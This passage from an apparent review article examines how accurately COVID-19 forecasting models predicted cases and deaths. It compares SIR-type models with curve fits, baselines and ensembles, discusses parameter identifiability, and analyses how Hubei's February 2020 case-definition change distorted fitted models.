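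But the lockdown models had an advantage over the curves because they included the date on which growth changed and the delay between infection and report, which averaged 10.5 days. People whose cases were reported on 8 February had, on average, caught the virus around 28 January. When the models forecast from 1 February, many of the people who would enter the count in the next week were already infected. Including the delay lets a model continue the earlier growth for a while and then slow it as the lockdown's effect reaches the reports. With a Richards curve, the slowdown has to be estimated from reported cases that hardly show it yet.

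Neither advantage requires much theory of transmission. The exponential model, with only two growth rates and a delay, had half the SIR model's error in the forecast from 5 February. Miyama and colleagues suggest that the SIR model forecast too many cases because it treated all 1.4 billion people in China as susceptible and equally likely to meet. Another difference is that when transmission changes, new infections drop in a single step in their SIR model but begin to decline gradually in the exponential model.

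The evidence is also thin, covering only three overlapping weeks in one country. Miyama and colleagues built the models knowing that the lockdown had worked. Because the case definition changed during the last forecast week, they left out 13 and 14 February and then tried reducing the counts from 15 February onwards, in case the new definition had inflated them. With a 30% reduction, the Richards curve's error fell to 500 and the SIR model's rose to 1,025, which reversed their order. The exponential model still had the smallest error, at 364.

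The American and Chinese results are compatible. Banholzer and colleagues gave none of their five models the dates of any restrictions, so all five had to extrapolate from recent trends. In the Chinese test, only the mechanistic models included the date of the restrictions, the most important fact about the period. A fairer test of mechanism would have given the Richards curve the same date and delay.

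### American forecasts made in real time

The Forecast Hub avoids the problem of hindsight because teams submitted their forecasts every week during the pandemic. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) scored 9.7 million of the Hub's case forecasts, which were made from July 2020 to December 2021 and looked one to four weeks ahead. They divided each team's WIS by the baseline's and adjusted for missing forecasts.

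Seven of 22 teams beat the no-change baseline for states and territories, and 11 did so for the whole country. The seven included mechanistic, statistical and machine-learning models, as well as combinations. The paper's abstract says that most forecasts beat the baseline, but these counts do not support that.

Most teams were far too confident. Some teams' 95% intervals contained the outcome as little as 23% of the time, and no team's 50% intervals contained it more than 36% of the time. Only the LNQ-ens1 model had 95% intervals that contained at least 90% of outcomes at every geographic level. Forecasts were generally worse for small counties than for states, probably because chance matters more where there are few cases.

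### Error by horizon and at turning points

Chharia and colleagues examined American case forecasts and found a typical error of just under 25% one week ahead and about 50% four weeks ahead. At four weeks, the no-change rule had an error of 48%, and a straight-line extension of the latest trend had an error of 54%. About two-thirds of the models did worse than the no-change rule.

The error doubled as the horizon increased from one week to four. It would have more than doubled if a model had been wrong about growth by the same amount every day. Overestimates of 25% after one week and 50% after four correspond to daily growth errors of about 3.2 and 1.4 percentage points. One explanation is that much of the one-week error is reporting noise, which does not build up over time. Another is that overestimates of growth in one week are partly canceled by underestimates in the next.

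Forecasts did worse than these averages in the weeks that mattered most. Lopez and colleagues sorted the weeks in each state into rising, peak, falling and low phases. Teams generally forecast too few cases during rises and too many during falls. Forecasts of an increase were most common for weeks that turned out to be the peak, so the models tended to predict a rise just as it ended. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the 95% intervals of the Hub's combined forecast contained fewer than half of the states' outcomes even one week ahead.

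The baseline always forecasts a flat line, so it also missed every rise and fall. It still outscored most teams in those phases because its prediction ranges were wider. Many teams predicted the right direction but lost points because they were too confident about how fast cases would change.

The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021, at the start of the Omicron wave. In the last set, the reported counts fell outside the forecasts' 95% intervals in most places at every horizon.

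### Results by type of model

Chharia and colleagues sorted 51 of the Hub's models into types and compared their four-week errors in four waves. In three of the waves, compartmental models, the family that includes SIR, had mean errors close to those of machine-learning models.

| Wave | Compartmental models | Machine-learning models |
|---|---|---|
| July to August 2020 | 31% | 32% |
| September 2020 to February 2021 | 45% | 44% |
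| February to July 2021 | 63% | 63% |
| July 2021 to January 2022 | 92% | 44% |

In the last wave, which included Delta and the start of Omicron, the compartmental models did much worse on average, but six of them still beat both simple benchmarks, compared with only one machine-learning model. A few forecasts that are far too high can easily distort a mean percentage error, because a forecast can be too high by any amount but too low by at most 100%. For example, the mean error of hybrid models was 25% in the first wave and 1,421% in the third.

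The model-type labels are also doubtful. Chharia and colleagues class Microsoft's DeepSTIA, a neural network, as a compartmental model and the Hub's no-change baseline as an ensemble. Their finding that no type was best in every wave probably holds despite such problems, but small differences between types may not be reliable.

In *Relating forecast performance to methodology*, Sherratt, Grah and colleagues examined forecasts of weekly deaths in 32 European countries. They pointed out that teams differ both in model structure and in whether they tune a model to each country. Comparing models by structure alone can therefore lead researchers to attribute the benefit of local tuning to a model's equations.

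### The Euler forecast of deaths

Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because people who die of COVID-19 are usually counted as cases first. Lopez and colleagues note that most teams in the American Hub beat the baseline for deaths.

The simple "Euler" forecast in *On the accuracy of short-term COVID-19 fatality forecasts* does not use that information. It is the smoothed same-increase rule that nearly matched the CDC ensemble one week ahead in the earlier comparison. For longer horizons, it adds the latest smoothed weekly change once for each week ahead. If 5,000 people died this week and the smoothed change is 300, the forecast is 5,300 deaths for next week and 6,200 for the week four weeks ahead. The name comes from Euler's method for solving differential equations, which also extends the current slope.

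In Europe from May 2021 to January 2022, the Euler forecast's one-week errors totaled 28,769 deaths, compared with 30,942 for the official European ensemble and 30,353 for the no-change rule. The Euler forecast was closer than the ensemble in only 36% of the comparisons, but the ensemble's total error was higher because its misses were larger.

The Euler forecast fell behind the CDC ensemble at longer horizons. Four weeks ahead, the ensemble's errors from June 2020 to June 2021 added up to 87,717 deaths, about 35% less than the Euler forecast's. In the data extended to January 2022, the Euler forecast was closer in only 16% of the four-week comparisons. It projects deaths along a straight line, so it misses any change of direction, and four weeks is long enough for one to occur. The ensemble's members could also use case counts, which had often changed direction before deaths did.

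### A four-country test from 2026

The no-change rule was far more accurate than the other four methods in *An empirical evaluation of mathematical, machine learning, and hybrid modeling approaches* (Satwani and Mishra, 2026). Satwani and Mishra fitted models to cases in India, the United States, Italy and Japan up to 29 July 2022 and tested them on the next 223 days. The SEIR model's transmission rate could change every two weeks during the fitting period and then stayed at its last value. One hybrid used machine learning to predict the transmission rate, and another used it to correct the SEIR model's errors. The fifth method was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The table gives mean percentage errors.

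| Method | India | United States | Italy | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-change rule | 7% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| SEIR | 100% | 57% | 79% | 90% |
| SEIR with learned transmission rate | 100% | 57% | 79% | 89% |
| SEIR with learned correction | 1,021% | 55% | 57% | 89% |
| Random forest | 2,011% | 57% | 67% | 71% |

The comparison was unequal because the three methods did not have equally recent data. The no-change rule used each day's true count to forecast the next day. The SEIR model received no data after July 2022, so by the end it was forecasting more than seven months ahead. The random forest received new counts, but the latest one it used was a week old.

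The rule was also more accurate because Satwani and Mishra forecast a seven-day average centred on each day, so the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday share six of their seven days. Tuesday's average also includes the counts for Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. Nobody could have calculated it on Tuesday evening, so a real forecaster could not have achieved the rule's 4% error this way. A fair version would have held the count of 29 July constant for all 223 days.

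In the comparison between SEIR and its hybrids, learning the transmission rate made almost no difference. The learned correction reduced the root mean squared error by 13% in India and by 1% to 4% elsewhere, but raised India's mean absolute error from 3,122 to 4,377 cases a day. None of the fitted models predicted the new waves.

The results are weak evidence about the best current machine learning methods. The random forest used fixed settings and 11 inputs, all past counts, past reproduction numbers or calendar variables. Satwani and Mishra did not test pretrained networks like those that did well in *EpiCastBench*.

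### Where the differences come from

Weekday effects explain little of the difference in weekly scores between models. EpiNow2 adjusts for weekdays and EpiEstim does not, yet Banholzer and colleagues found similar overall scores for the two. Summing forecasts by week removes most of the weekday pattern, and EpiEstim worked best with a seven-day window, which includes each weekday once. The adjustment could matter much more when comparing forecasts of daily counts.

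Extra data can help beyond the first week. *Spatiotemporal prediction of COVID-19 cases using inter- and intra-county proxies* describes a machine-learning model that used Facebook data on movement and social connections between American counties. Its mean absolute error was 6% lower than that of the Hub's baseline at two weeks, 13% lower at three and 19% lower at four. The model differed from the baseline in both method and data, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the data. Lopez and colleagues describe the gains from internet searches, medical claims and online surveys as modest.

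Combined forecasts have performed most consistently. The Hub's ensemble took the median of all teams' forecasts. Only it and LNQ-ens1, which combined three machine-learning models, matched or beat the baseline in every state and territory. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* found that an equally weighted ensemble also performed consistently well from March 2021 to March 2022. Combining helps partly because different teams' errors cancel and partly because the combined ranges are less overconfident. Weighting teams by past accuracy did not improve on the plain median in the American Hub, where teams joined and left and had short records.

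The effect of tuning is harder to isolate. The LNQ-ens1 team chose its weights by hand every week and stopped forecasting in June 2021, before the Delta wave. Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether the team's success came from the weights, the data or one of the three models. They recommend removing one component at a time and rerunning the forecasts on a fixed set of data.

The clearest benefit of mechanistic modelling in these studies was in China, and it came from a known delay and a known lockdown date, both of which a curve-fitting model could also use. Mechanistic models differ from curve-fitting models in having an equation for how infected people meet susceptible ones, and that equation has not produced a consistent advantage in forecasts one to four weeks ahead.

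<!-- Editor's note: the German–Polish study (Bracher et al.) is left out. The research note says its presumed preprint was refused as not to be used, and it is unclear whether that covers the published version. Also missing, for lack of pages with results: 2025–26 influenza and COVID-19 hub evaluations, language-model or AI-written forecasters, and European scores by model type. -->

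## What an accurate forecast leaves unknown about transmission

Chen and colleagues fault curve fits for lacking "physical insights" but never define the phrase. The claim that a model offers insight can be tested if it means that the model's transmission and recovery rates match independent measurements, that its predictions hold when people change their contacts, and that it correctly explains the peak. A small forecast error alone does not show any of these things, because models that differ in all three respects can make the same forecast.

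### Two epidemics with the same forecast

Suppose two cities each have 1,000 infected people, and the number grows by 5% a day in both. An infection lasts five days on average in one city and 20 days in the other. The SIR equations forecast 1,050 infected people tomorrow in both cities, since β − γ is 0.05 in each.

| | Five-day infection | 20-day infection |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate β | 0.25 | 0.10 |
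| Recovery rate γ | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Infected tomorrow | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| Reproduction number | 1.25 | 2 |
| Daily change if transmission halves | −7.5% | 0% |
| Infected two weeks after halving | 336 | 1,000 |
| Cut in transmission that stops growth | 20% | 50% |
| Highest share infected at once | 2% | 15% |
| Share ever infected | 37% | 80% |

Halving transmission lowers β to 0.125 in the five-day city, well below γ, so the epidemic shrinks by 7.5% a day. In the 20-day city, β falls to 0.05, which equals γ, so the epidemic neither grows nor shrinks. The last two rows assume that nobody changes their behaviour and that almost everyone is susceptible at first. Under those assumptions, the share of people ever infected, r, satisfies 1 − r = e^(−R₀r).

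Counting every infection would distinguish the cities, because the five-day city has 250 new infections a day and the 20-day city has 100. Case reports might not. A health department that receives 100 reports a day might be seeing every infection in the 20-day city or 40% of those in the five-day city, and in both cases the reports grow by 5% a day.

Even with the right β, the predicted effect of a measure depends on how the modeller represents contacts. In the SIR equations, halving contacts halves β. Chen and colleagues also study a network model in which everyone keeps a fraction a of their usual contacts. A meeting takes place only if both people keep it, so the reproduction number falls to a² times its old value. Halving everyone's contacts would then cut transmission to a quarter, and the daily decline would be 13.75% in the five-day city and 2.5% in the 20-day city.

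### New York's Omicron wave

The same ambiguity appears in real data. Shayak, Jahedi and Yorke (2024), in *Ambiguity in the use of SIR models to fit epidemic incidence data*, fitted the SIR model to New York City's Omicron wave, using 84 days of smoothed counts from 28 November 2021. They fixed the average infectious period at different values and let a computer choose the other parameters. Two of the fits gave almost identical curves:

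| | 2.9-day infectious period | 25.6-day infectious period |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction number | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Share of susceptible people infected | 59% | 99.6% |
| Error of the fit | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Early growth rate per day | 0.174 | 0.175 |
| Cut in transmission that stops early growth | 34% | 82% |

Every infectious period between these two fitted about equally well. The smallest error came from a period of 25.6 days, which is far longer than Shayak and colleagues would have expected, so a modeller who took the best fit would have chosen an implausible value.

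They also show mathematically why such fits exist. For any reproduction number above 1, the SIR equations produce a single wave of new infections. A longer infectious period stretches the wave in time, an earlier start shifts it, and a scaling factor changes its height. With these three adjustments, a modeller can match the total number of cases, their average date and their spread around that date. After that, only finer details of the wave's shape differ between reproduction numbers.

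Those details are small compared with the errors in real data. Shayak and colleagues generated an artificial wave with an infectious period of seven days and a reproduction number of 2. When they fixed the period at 20 days, the best fit had a reproduction number of 3.8 and an error of 1.2%. Fixing it at two days gave a reproduction number of 1.3 and an error of 3.1%. The SIR model's error on the New York data was about 6% whatever the infectious period.

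The scaling factor combines two unknowns, the number of people at risk and the share of infections that were reported. If all 8.8 million New Yorkers were susceptible, the 2.9-day fit implies that about 20% of infections were reported, and the 25.6-day fit implies 12%. *Modeling Insights from COVID-19 Incidence Data* has the same problem with its fit to California's Omicron surge. A simple SIR curve with a reproduction number of about 3 matches the surge closely, but in a population of 12 million, while California has about 39 million people. The wave might have spread among only some Californians, or most infections might have gone unreported.

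More detailed models don't solve this. Shayak and colleagues describe a model with 30 groups, divided by age, previous exposure and number of social contacts. It needs 900 reproduction numbers, one for each pair of infecting and infected groups, and nearly all of them can't be determined from case totals.

### Structural and practical identifiability

Parameters are identifiable if data can determine a single set of values for them. *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (Melikechi, Young and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of identifiability. Parameters are structurally identifiable if only one set of values fits perfect data, and practically identifiable if noisy data are still enough to distinguish between different values.

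Noise-free case data determine the SIR model's β and γ uniquely when the modeller knows how many people were infected at the start and what share of infections is reported. To test estimation from noisy data, Melikechi and colleagues simulated an epidemic among 10 million people with β = 0.21 and γ = 0.07, which give a reproduction number of 3. They added random noise to the daily infections 1,000 times and refitted the model each time. The estimated reproduction numbers ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even though the data continued until more than half the population had been infected.

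The estimates of β and γ lay close to a line on which β − γ stays constant, so the data had determined the growth rate and little else. Melikechi and colleagues chose heavy noise for illustration, with a standard deviation of about 32,000 infections a day, roughly a tenth of the peak. But they also gave the fitting procedure the true initial conditions and reporting fraction, which nobody has in a real outbreak. *The challenges of modeling and forecasting the spread of COVID-19* (2020) describes the same difficulty with early COVID-19 counts, where several combinations of parameters fitted almost equally well.

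### Data that separate the fits

A measurement independent of the case counts can remove the ambiguity. In the SIR model, the early growth rate equals (R₀ − 1) divided by the infectious period. If doctors following individual New York patients had found an average infectious period of five days, the growth rate of 0.175 would imply a reproduction number of about 1.9. Shayak and colleagues recommend measuring either the infectious period by following patients or the reproduction number by contact tracing, and then fitting the remaining parameters.

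Antibody surveys measure how many people have been infected, including those whose infections were never reported. In April 2020, New York State announced that 13.9% of about 3,000 people tested had antibodies, a result cited by Chen and colleagues. Comparing such a survey with the official case total gives an estimate of the reporting fraction. After a wave ends, the survey can also give the reproduction number through the equation for r above. If 59% of susceptible people in New York had caught Omicron, the reproduction number would be 1.5, and if nearly everyone had, it would be 5.5. This calculation works only if contacts stayed roughly constant during the wave and the test can distinguish infection from vaccination.

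An accurate outside measurement may still be the wrong number to put into a simple model. *Predictability* (2020) points out that omitting features from a model changes what its rates mean. Suppose patients shed virus for ten days but stay at home after three. An SIR model with no group for isolated people then needs an infectious period much closer to three days than ten.

Changes in testing add another unknown. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* (2020) reports that, in numerical experiments, estimates of the transmission rate got worse when the under-count was allowed to vary more freely over time. One antibody survey gives the reporting fraction for only one period, so a modeller needs repeated surveys if testing keeps changing.

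### The reproduction number of 12.59

The time-dependent SIR model avoids the ambiguity by using the official number of recoveries, which lets Chen and colleagues calculate β and γ separately. The reproduction number is then only as good as the recovery reports. For the United States on 31 March 2020 they obtained 12.59. Because the recovery data were noisy, they also printed values for several assumed recovery times:

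| Country | 14-day recovery | 28-day recovery | 42-day recovery | From reported recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.13 | 4.26 | 6.39 | 12.59 |
| Germany | 1.49 | 2.98 | 4.48 | 2.80 |
| Italy | 0.79 | 1.59 | 2.38 | 3.08 |
| South Korea | 0.44 | 0.88 | 1.33 | 1.68 |

β and γ share a denominator, the number currently infected, which cancels in the ratio β/γ. The figure of 12.59 therefore means that the United States reported 12.59 new cases for every reported recovery or death. If officials had recorded twice as many recoveries and deaths that day, the "reproduction number" would have been 6.3, with no difference in how the virus spread.

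The American figures imply that β was about 0.152 and that the average infection lasted 83 days, although the country had confirmed its first case only ten weeks earlier. An 83-day recovery time is a worse estimate of how long people are infectious than 14 days, but it forecasts the official count better. With it, the number currently infected grows by 14% a day. A 14-day recovery time gives growth of only 8%, so the next day's forecast would be about 5% too low if recoveries continued to enter the records as slowly as before.

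For Italy and South Korea, whether the epidemic appears to be growing or shrinking depends on the choice of recovery time. Chen and colleagues concluded that Italy seemed to be gaining control and that South Korea was able to control the disease. These conclusions fit the 14-day values, which are below 1, better than the values of 3.08 and 1.68 from their own model. They may well have been right, but they did not base their conclusions on the measured rates.

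Researchers had encountered this problem when modeling SARS in Hong Kong. *Plausible models for propagation of the SARS virus* describes an SIR model refitted every day to a ten-day window of data. The simulated epidemic had the right shape but the wrong size, and the paper concludes that the fitted rates "do not reflect reality".

### Why cases stopped rising

An epidemic can level off because susceptible people run out or because transmission falls, and the two causes can produce very similar curves. In the logistic transmission equation, growth slows as susceptible people become scarce. *Time-dependent SI model for epidemiology and applications to Covid-19* (2020) studies a model without recovery in which the transmission rate itself decays exponentially. If the population is very large, almost nobody runs out of susceptible contacts, and infections follow

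dX/dt = β₀e^(−κt)X

where κ is the speed of the decay. The solution is the Gompertz curve, another S-shape that statisticians often fit to case counts. A forecaster could use either curve without knowing whether immunity or changed behaviour would end the growth.

Pollicott, Wang and Weiss (2009) prove in *Recovering the time-dependent transmission rate from infection data* that, for a given recovery rate, an SIR model with a time-varying β can exactly reproduce any smooth infection curve, as long as infections never fall faster than recovery alone would allow. Different starting values of β give different histories of transmission, all with the same infections but with different numbers of susceptible people. Chen and colleagues select one of these histories by assumption when they set S/n to 1.

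When Pollicott and colleagues applied their method to British measles cases from 1948 to 1956, their estimates of when the transmission rate β changed were much more reliable than their estimates of its level. Changing the starting value altered the level of β and sometimes made it drift upwards, but cycles of one year and of four months always remained. The cycles also remained after they corrected for the roughly half of cases that went unreported. Transmission was lowest in July and August, when schools were closed, and the four-month cycle matched the three school terms.

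Chen and colleagues' β for Wuhan peaked on 26 January 2020 and had dropped sharply by 28 January. They suggest that people rushing out of the city around the lockdown of 23 January caused the rise, and that the restrictions caused the fall. This explanation allows three days for incubation but no time for seeking care, testing and reporting. If the delay from infection to report averaged 10.5 days, the figure Miyama and colleagues used, the cases reported on 26 January would have come from infections around 16 January, a week before the lockdown. The lockdown may explain much of the later decline in β, but the first drop came too early for the lockdown to have caused it.

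Part of that drop could come from how the model calculates β. Suppose new cases stay at 1,000 a day while the number of people currently infected doubles from 5,000 to 10,000 because few patients have recovered yet. The calculated β halves from 0.2 to 0.1. Transmission per infected person has truly fallen only if all 10,000 can still infect others, and many of them would be in hospital.

A modeller can include behaviour directly in the equations, but case counts may not be enough to measure it. In *Bayesian calibration of adaptive-behavior SIR models for multi-wave COVID-19 incidence*, Barboza, Pasquier and colleagues (2026) fitted four SIR models to weekly cases in New York City from June to December 2020. Two of the models let people reduce their contacts as infections became more common, after a delay of up to four weeks. One version had a typical error of 1,038 cases a week, compared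 with 1,356 for a similar model without the behavioural response, though its score for the whole range of outcomes was no better.

The improved fit provided little information about behaviour. High transmission produced much the same curve as low transmission if people cut their contacts at a lower infection level. When Barboza and colleagues let transmission differ between waves and allowed any value from 0.4 to 3.0, the plausible range for the first wave was still 0.43 to 2.81. The data also could not determine the delay before people responded. Barboza and colleagues used only confirmed cases, and data on movement or contacts might have separated the effect of transmission from that of reduced contacts.

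### Systematic errors in the University of Texas model

A mechanistic model can also err repeatedly in the same direction. *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* examines 246 sets of forecasts that the University of Texas COVID-19 Modeling Consortium issued for the Austin area between August 2020 and April 2022. Local officials relied on the consortium's work when they set up staged restrictions. The forecasts covered hospital patients, intensive care patients and deaths up to 20 days ahead.

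The model tended to forecast too many hospital and intensive care patients, especially at longer horizons, and the excess was larger while the numbers were rising. In one regression, the average error for hospital patients was 126 higher during rises than during falls. The bias was weaker for deaths. Since forecasters knew at the time whether admissions had been rising, they could in principle have corrected for this pattern.

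*The disutility of compartmental model forecasts* attributes the model's errors to the assumption that people mix at random and to other simplifications, but it doesn't test any of these causes. It measures errors in patients instead of percentages, so the errors may be larger during a surge partly because more people are in hospital. It also doesn't compare the model with a benchmark. Its conclusion that the findings apply to all compartmental models goes too far. Teams in the American Forecast Hub generally made the opposite error, forecasting too few cases during rises. The paper itself mentions that one of IHME's later models, which had an SEIR stage, was the most accurate of seven in another comparison.

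The Texas results are evidence that a transmission equation does not guarantee good predictions when behaviour changes. The consortium used mobile phone data to adjust its transmission rate for social distancing, but its forecasts were still too high during surges.

### The case for forecasting without explaining

A hospital manager scheduling nurses for next week needs to know how many patients to expect, but doesn't need to know the reason for that number to do so. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, treats explanation and prediction as separate goals that call for different ways of modelling. As the textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) summarises the distinction, an explanatory modeller states causal hypotheses and tests them with data, while a predictive modeller may use any method that produces predictions of new observations.

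On this view, Chen and colleagues' complaint about curve fits is irrelevant to short-term forecasting. A wrong parameter does no harm if its effect on the forecast is small or if another error cancels it. A correct but complicated model can even forecast worse than a crude one, because each extra parameter must be estimated from a short, noisy series. Banholzer and colleagues concluded from their American comparison that knowledge of disease dynamics did not improve forecasts one and two weeks ahead.

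They still want to keep mechanistic models for questions such as the effect of vaccines or the arrival of a new variant. A curve fitted to last month's cases contains no information about a vaccine that nobody has received yet, whereas a modeller using the SIR equations can move vaccinated people out of the susceptible group. But the result depends on the parameters that a short-term forecast leaves undetermined. If vaccination made 30% of each of the two example cities immune, infections would fall by 2.5% a day in the five-day city and continue to rise by 2% a day in the 20-day city. A modeller who had validated the equations only on next-day forecasts could not tell which result to expect.

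### When a mechanism improves a forecast

A mechanism can improve a forecast when conditions are about to change in a known way and the modeller has a good estimate of the effect. The models that included the Chinese lockdown had this advantage. Banholzer and colleagues describe standard forecasts as projections that assume nothing will change. They cite a comparison in which the combined forecasts of human volunteers were more accurate than those of mechanistic models, which often overshot the peaks. This may be because people can allow for restrictions that a government is introducing that week.

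Equations can also anticipate the depletion of susceptible people if the wave is large and the modeller knows how many people remain at risk. Early in such a wave, the two example cities would have identical case curves, but one would peak with 2% of its people infected at once and the other with 15%. A transmission equation can forecast the height of the peak only after antibody surveys or data on infection timing have narrowed down the reproduction number.

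Forecasts over longer horizons also depend more on what people do. *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts* reports that less than 0.5% of Wuhan's population had been infected by mid-March 2020, whereas SIR models had generally suggested that 25% to 70% would be. The 0.5% appears to count only confirmed cases, but reaching even 25% would have required at least 50 infections for every confirmed case. The models had left out the strict social distancing that began on 23 January.

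Deng's SIR variant and Satwani and Mishra's SEIR model both held the transmission rate, β, constant after the forecast began, and their forecasts did poorly over weeks or months. An equation for infection does not determine the future value of β, so a long-range forecast needs a separate prediction of how people and governments will respond.

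## What the Hubei change of February 2020 did to fitted models

On 12 February 2020 Hubei reported 14,840 new cases, nine times as many as the day before. Doctors had diagnosed 13,332 of these patients from their symptoms and chest scans, without a positive laboratory test. The province had not previously counted such patients as confirmed cases. Its total rose to 48,206, according to Xinhua's *China's Hubei reports jump in new cases of COVID-19* (2020).

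### The counts from 11 to 20 February

*Revisions in the case definitions in mainland China* (2020), an explainer from the University of Hong Kong's School of Public Health, dates the new category to the fifth edition of the national guideline on 4 February. It allowed doctors in Hubei only to diagnose COVID-19 from a scan showing pneumonia and blood tests pointing to a virus. Hubei did not start adding these patients to its confirmed cases until 12 February.

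The World Health Organization (WHO) reported the two kinds of case separately for several days, so each can be followed. The figures for 14 February below come from subtracting cumulative counts.

| Date | Laboratory-confirmed | Clinically diagnosed | New cases in Hubei | Cumulative count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February | 1,638 | – | 1,638 | 33,366 |
| 12 February | 1,508 | 13,332 | 14,840 | 48,206 |
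| 13 February | 1,728 | 3,095 | 4,823 | 51,986 |
| 14 February | 1,282 | 1,138 | 2,420 | 54,406 |
| 15 February | 955 | 888 | 1,843 | 56,249 |

New laboratory-confirmed cases fell in Hubei on the day of the jump. They also fell in China as a whole, from 2,015 to 1,820, according to CIDRAP's *China reports gush of retrospective COVID-19 cases*. The cumulative count for 13 February is lower than the daily figures imply because officials removed 1,043 clinically diagnosed cases.

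On 19 February the sixth edition of the guideline dropped the category of clinically diagnosed cases, and WHO expected China to discard some of these cases as their tests came back negative. Hubei reported 349 new cases for that day, down from almost 1,700 the day before, according to Bloomberg's *The Chinese province at the heart of the coronavirus outbreak* (2020). On 21 February officials raised the figure to 775 because they had decided it was a mistake to subtract cases already counted, according to Reuters' *Hubei province revises Feb 19 new cases tally to 775*.

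### Why the rule changed and where the cases came from

Hospital laboratories could not run enough tests each day for all the patients, so the number of confirmed cases reflected laboratory capacity as well as illness. HKU School of Public Health calls this a "ceiling" effect. Test kits were also scarce and sometimes missed infections, according to Bloomberg. The province said it made the change so that patients with a clinical diagnosis would get the standard treatment for confirmed cases sooner.

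Most of the 13,332 patients had fallen ill some time earlier. Mike Ryan, the head of WHO's emergencies programme, told reporters that the cases went back "over days and weeks" (Nebehay, Reuters). WHO did not yet know how the cases were distributed over that period. WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for 13 February mentions a formal request to China for the dates.

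The daily counts also look like a backlog. Clinical diagnoses fell from 13,332 to 888 in three days, as they would once doctors had worked through a queue. The national list of suspected cases, which *Trend and forecasting of the COVID-19 outbreak in China* (Li and Feng, 2020) reproduces day by day, is another sign. On 7 and 8 February about 5,500 people left the list and officials confirmed about 6,100 cases. From 9 to 11 February about 23,800 left it, but officials confirmed only 7,555 cases. Some of the other 16,200 must have tested negative, but many may have been Hubei patients who already had a clinical diagnosis and entered the confirmed count on 12 February.

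Clinical diagnoses still made up 48% of Hubei's new cases on 15 February, so the province was counting more of its current patients as well as adding a backlog of earlier ones. The size of this increase is uncertain because patients with a clinical diagnosis no longer needed a test to be counted, and the laboratory-confirmed figures after 12 February may therefore be lower than they would have been under the old rule.

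### One false rate in the time-dependent SIR model

The time-dependent SIR model calculates each day's transmission rate, β, as the next day's new cases divided by X, the number of people currently infected. The National Health Commission's *Feb 12* (2020), *Feb 13* and *Feb 14* (2020) briefings contain most of the counts needed to calculate how the jump changed β. New cases here are changes in the cumulative count, so they account for the 1,043 cases removed from that count.

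| Rate dated | X that day | New cases the next day | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | 37,626 | 2,015 | 0.054 |
| 11 February | 38,800 | 15,151 | 0.390 |
| 12 February | 52,526 | 4,047 | 0.077 |
| 13 February | about 55,500 | 2,641 | 0.048 |

The rate for 11 February is seven times the previous day's. Dividing it by the recovery rate for 11 February gives a reproduction number of 10.6, up from 2.4. Transmission did not change that much overnight, and Chen and colleagues rightly say that the day's data have "no reference value".

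No model fitted to past counts could have forecast the jump. Applying the previous day's growth to X would have given about 40,000 for 12 February, 24% below the official count. The model's robustness depends on how the jump affects forecasts for the next few days. The model forecasts β from its last three values, so the false rate enters the forecasts for 13, 14 and 15 February as the newest, second newest and oldest value respectively. Chen and colleagues do not publish the weights. If each weight were one third, the false rate would make each of these forecasts of X about 11% too high.

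The false rate is no longer among the inputs to the forecast for 16 February. The slightly inflated rate for 12 February still is, but with a weight of one third it would add only about 1% to the forecast. Chen and colleagues mark the affected days in grey and report that the model has overcome the change and tracks the data accurately again after 16 February. One would expect recovery at about that time from the length of the filter alone.

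The false rate could also have affected the weights. The regression squares its errors, so a miss of 0.34 counts 289 times as much as a miss of 0.02. Chen and colleagues do not say whether they removed 11 February before fitting the regression. If they kept it, the damage could have lasted beyond the three days, although their reported errors suggest it was small.

It is also unclear whether their forecast of a turning point on 17 February used the false rate. They say they made the forecast on 14 February, when the false rate was still one of the last three values. But the caption of their graph gives 15 February as the last day of data, and by then the filter no longer used that rate.

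The new definition probably also moved the turning point. Of the 2,009 new cases in China on 15 February, only 1,121 had laboratory confirmation, according to WHO. Recoveries and deaths totalled 1,202 on 13 February and 1,530 on 16 February, so they probably exceeded 1,121 on 15 February. If officials had counted only laboratory-confirmed cases, β would then have fallen below the recovery rate by 14 February, three days before the date that Chen and colleagues forecast.

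The reversal on 19 February had the opposite effect and is much harder to notice. Mainland China first reported 394 new cases for that day, which gives a β of 0.007 for 18 February. Adding back Hubei's 426 cases doubles β to 0.014. But 426 cases are only 0.7% of the 57,805 people then infected, so a forecast of X could be off by 426 cases and still pass the 3% test.

### Curves and SIR models fitted to the cumulative count

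A backlog of cases added on one day produces a single extreme value in a series of new cases, but it raises the cumulative count for that day and every later day. No smooth curve fitted to the whole cumulative series can follow both the points before this step and those after it.

In *Estimation of the final size of the COVID-19 epidemic*, Batista (2020) refitted a logistic curve each day as new data arrived. He also reported daily fits of a standard SIR model with constant rates, starting from 12 February. He used worldwide counts, but 99% of the cases were in China as late as 20 February.

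| Data up to | Cumulative count | Final size, logistic | Peak of new cases, logistic | Final size, SIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February | 44,919 | 51,372 | 5 February | – |
| 12 February | 60,326 | 71,335 | 8 February | 77,625 |
| 14 February | 67,100 | 100,456 | 11 February | 116,275 |
| 18 February | 75,198 | 89,575 | 10 February | 92,546 |
| 25 February | 80,997 | 83,642 | 9 February | 84,456 |

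Part of the increase in the logistic final size was correct, because the official count had risen permanently and a forecast of that count had to rise too. But between 11 and 14 February the count grew by 49% while the estimated final size almost doubled. To pass near the points on both sides of the step, the fitted curve had to rise more slowly and for longer. Its growth rate fell from 0.28 to 0.19 per day and its midpoint moved six days later, which put the final size far above the latest count. The estimate came down again after more days with few new cases.

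The curve fitted before the change put the peak on 5 February. Two weeks after the change, the fitted curve still put it four days later, on 9 February, although past infections had not changed. The final fit to the cumulative count had an R² of 0.996, even though the series contained a step of about 15,000 cases.

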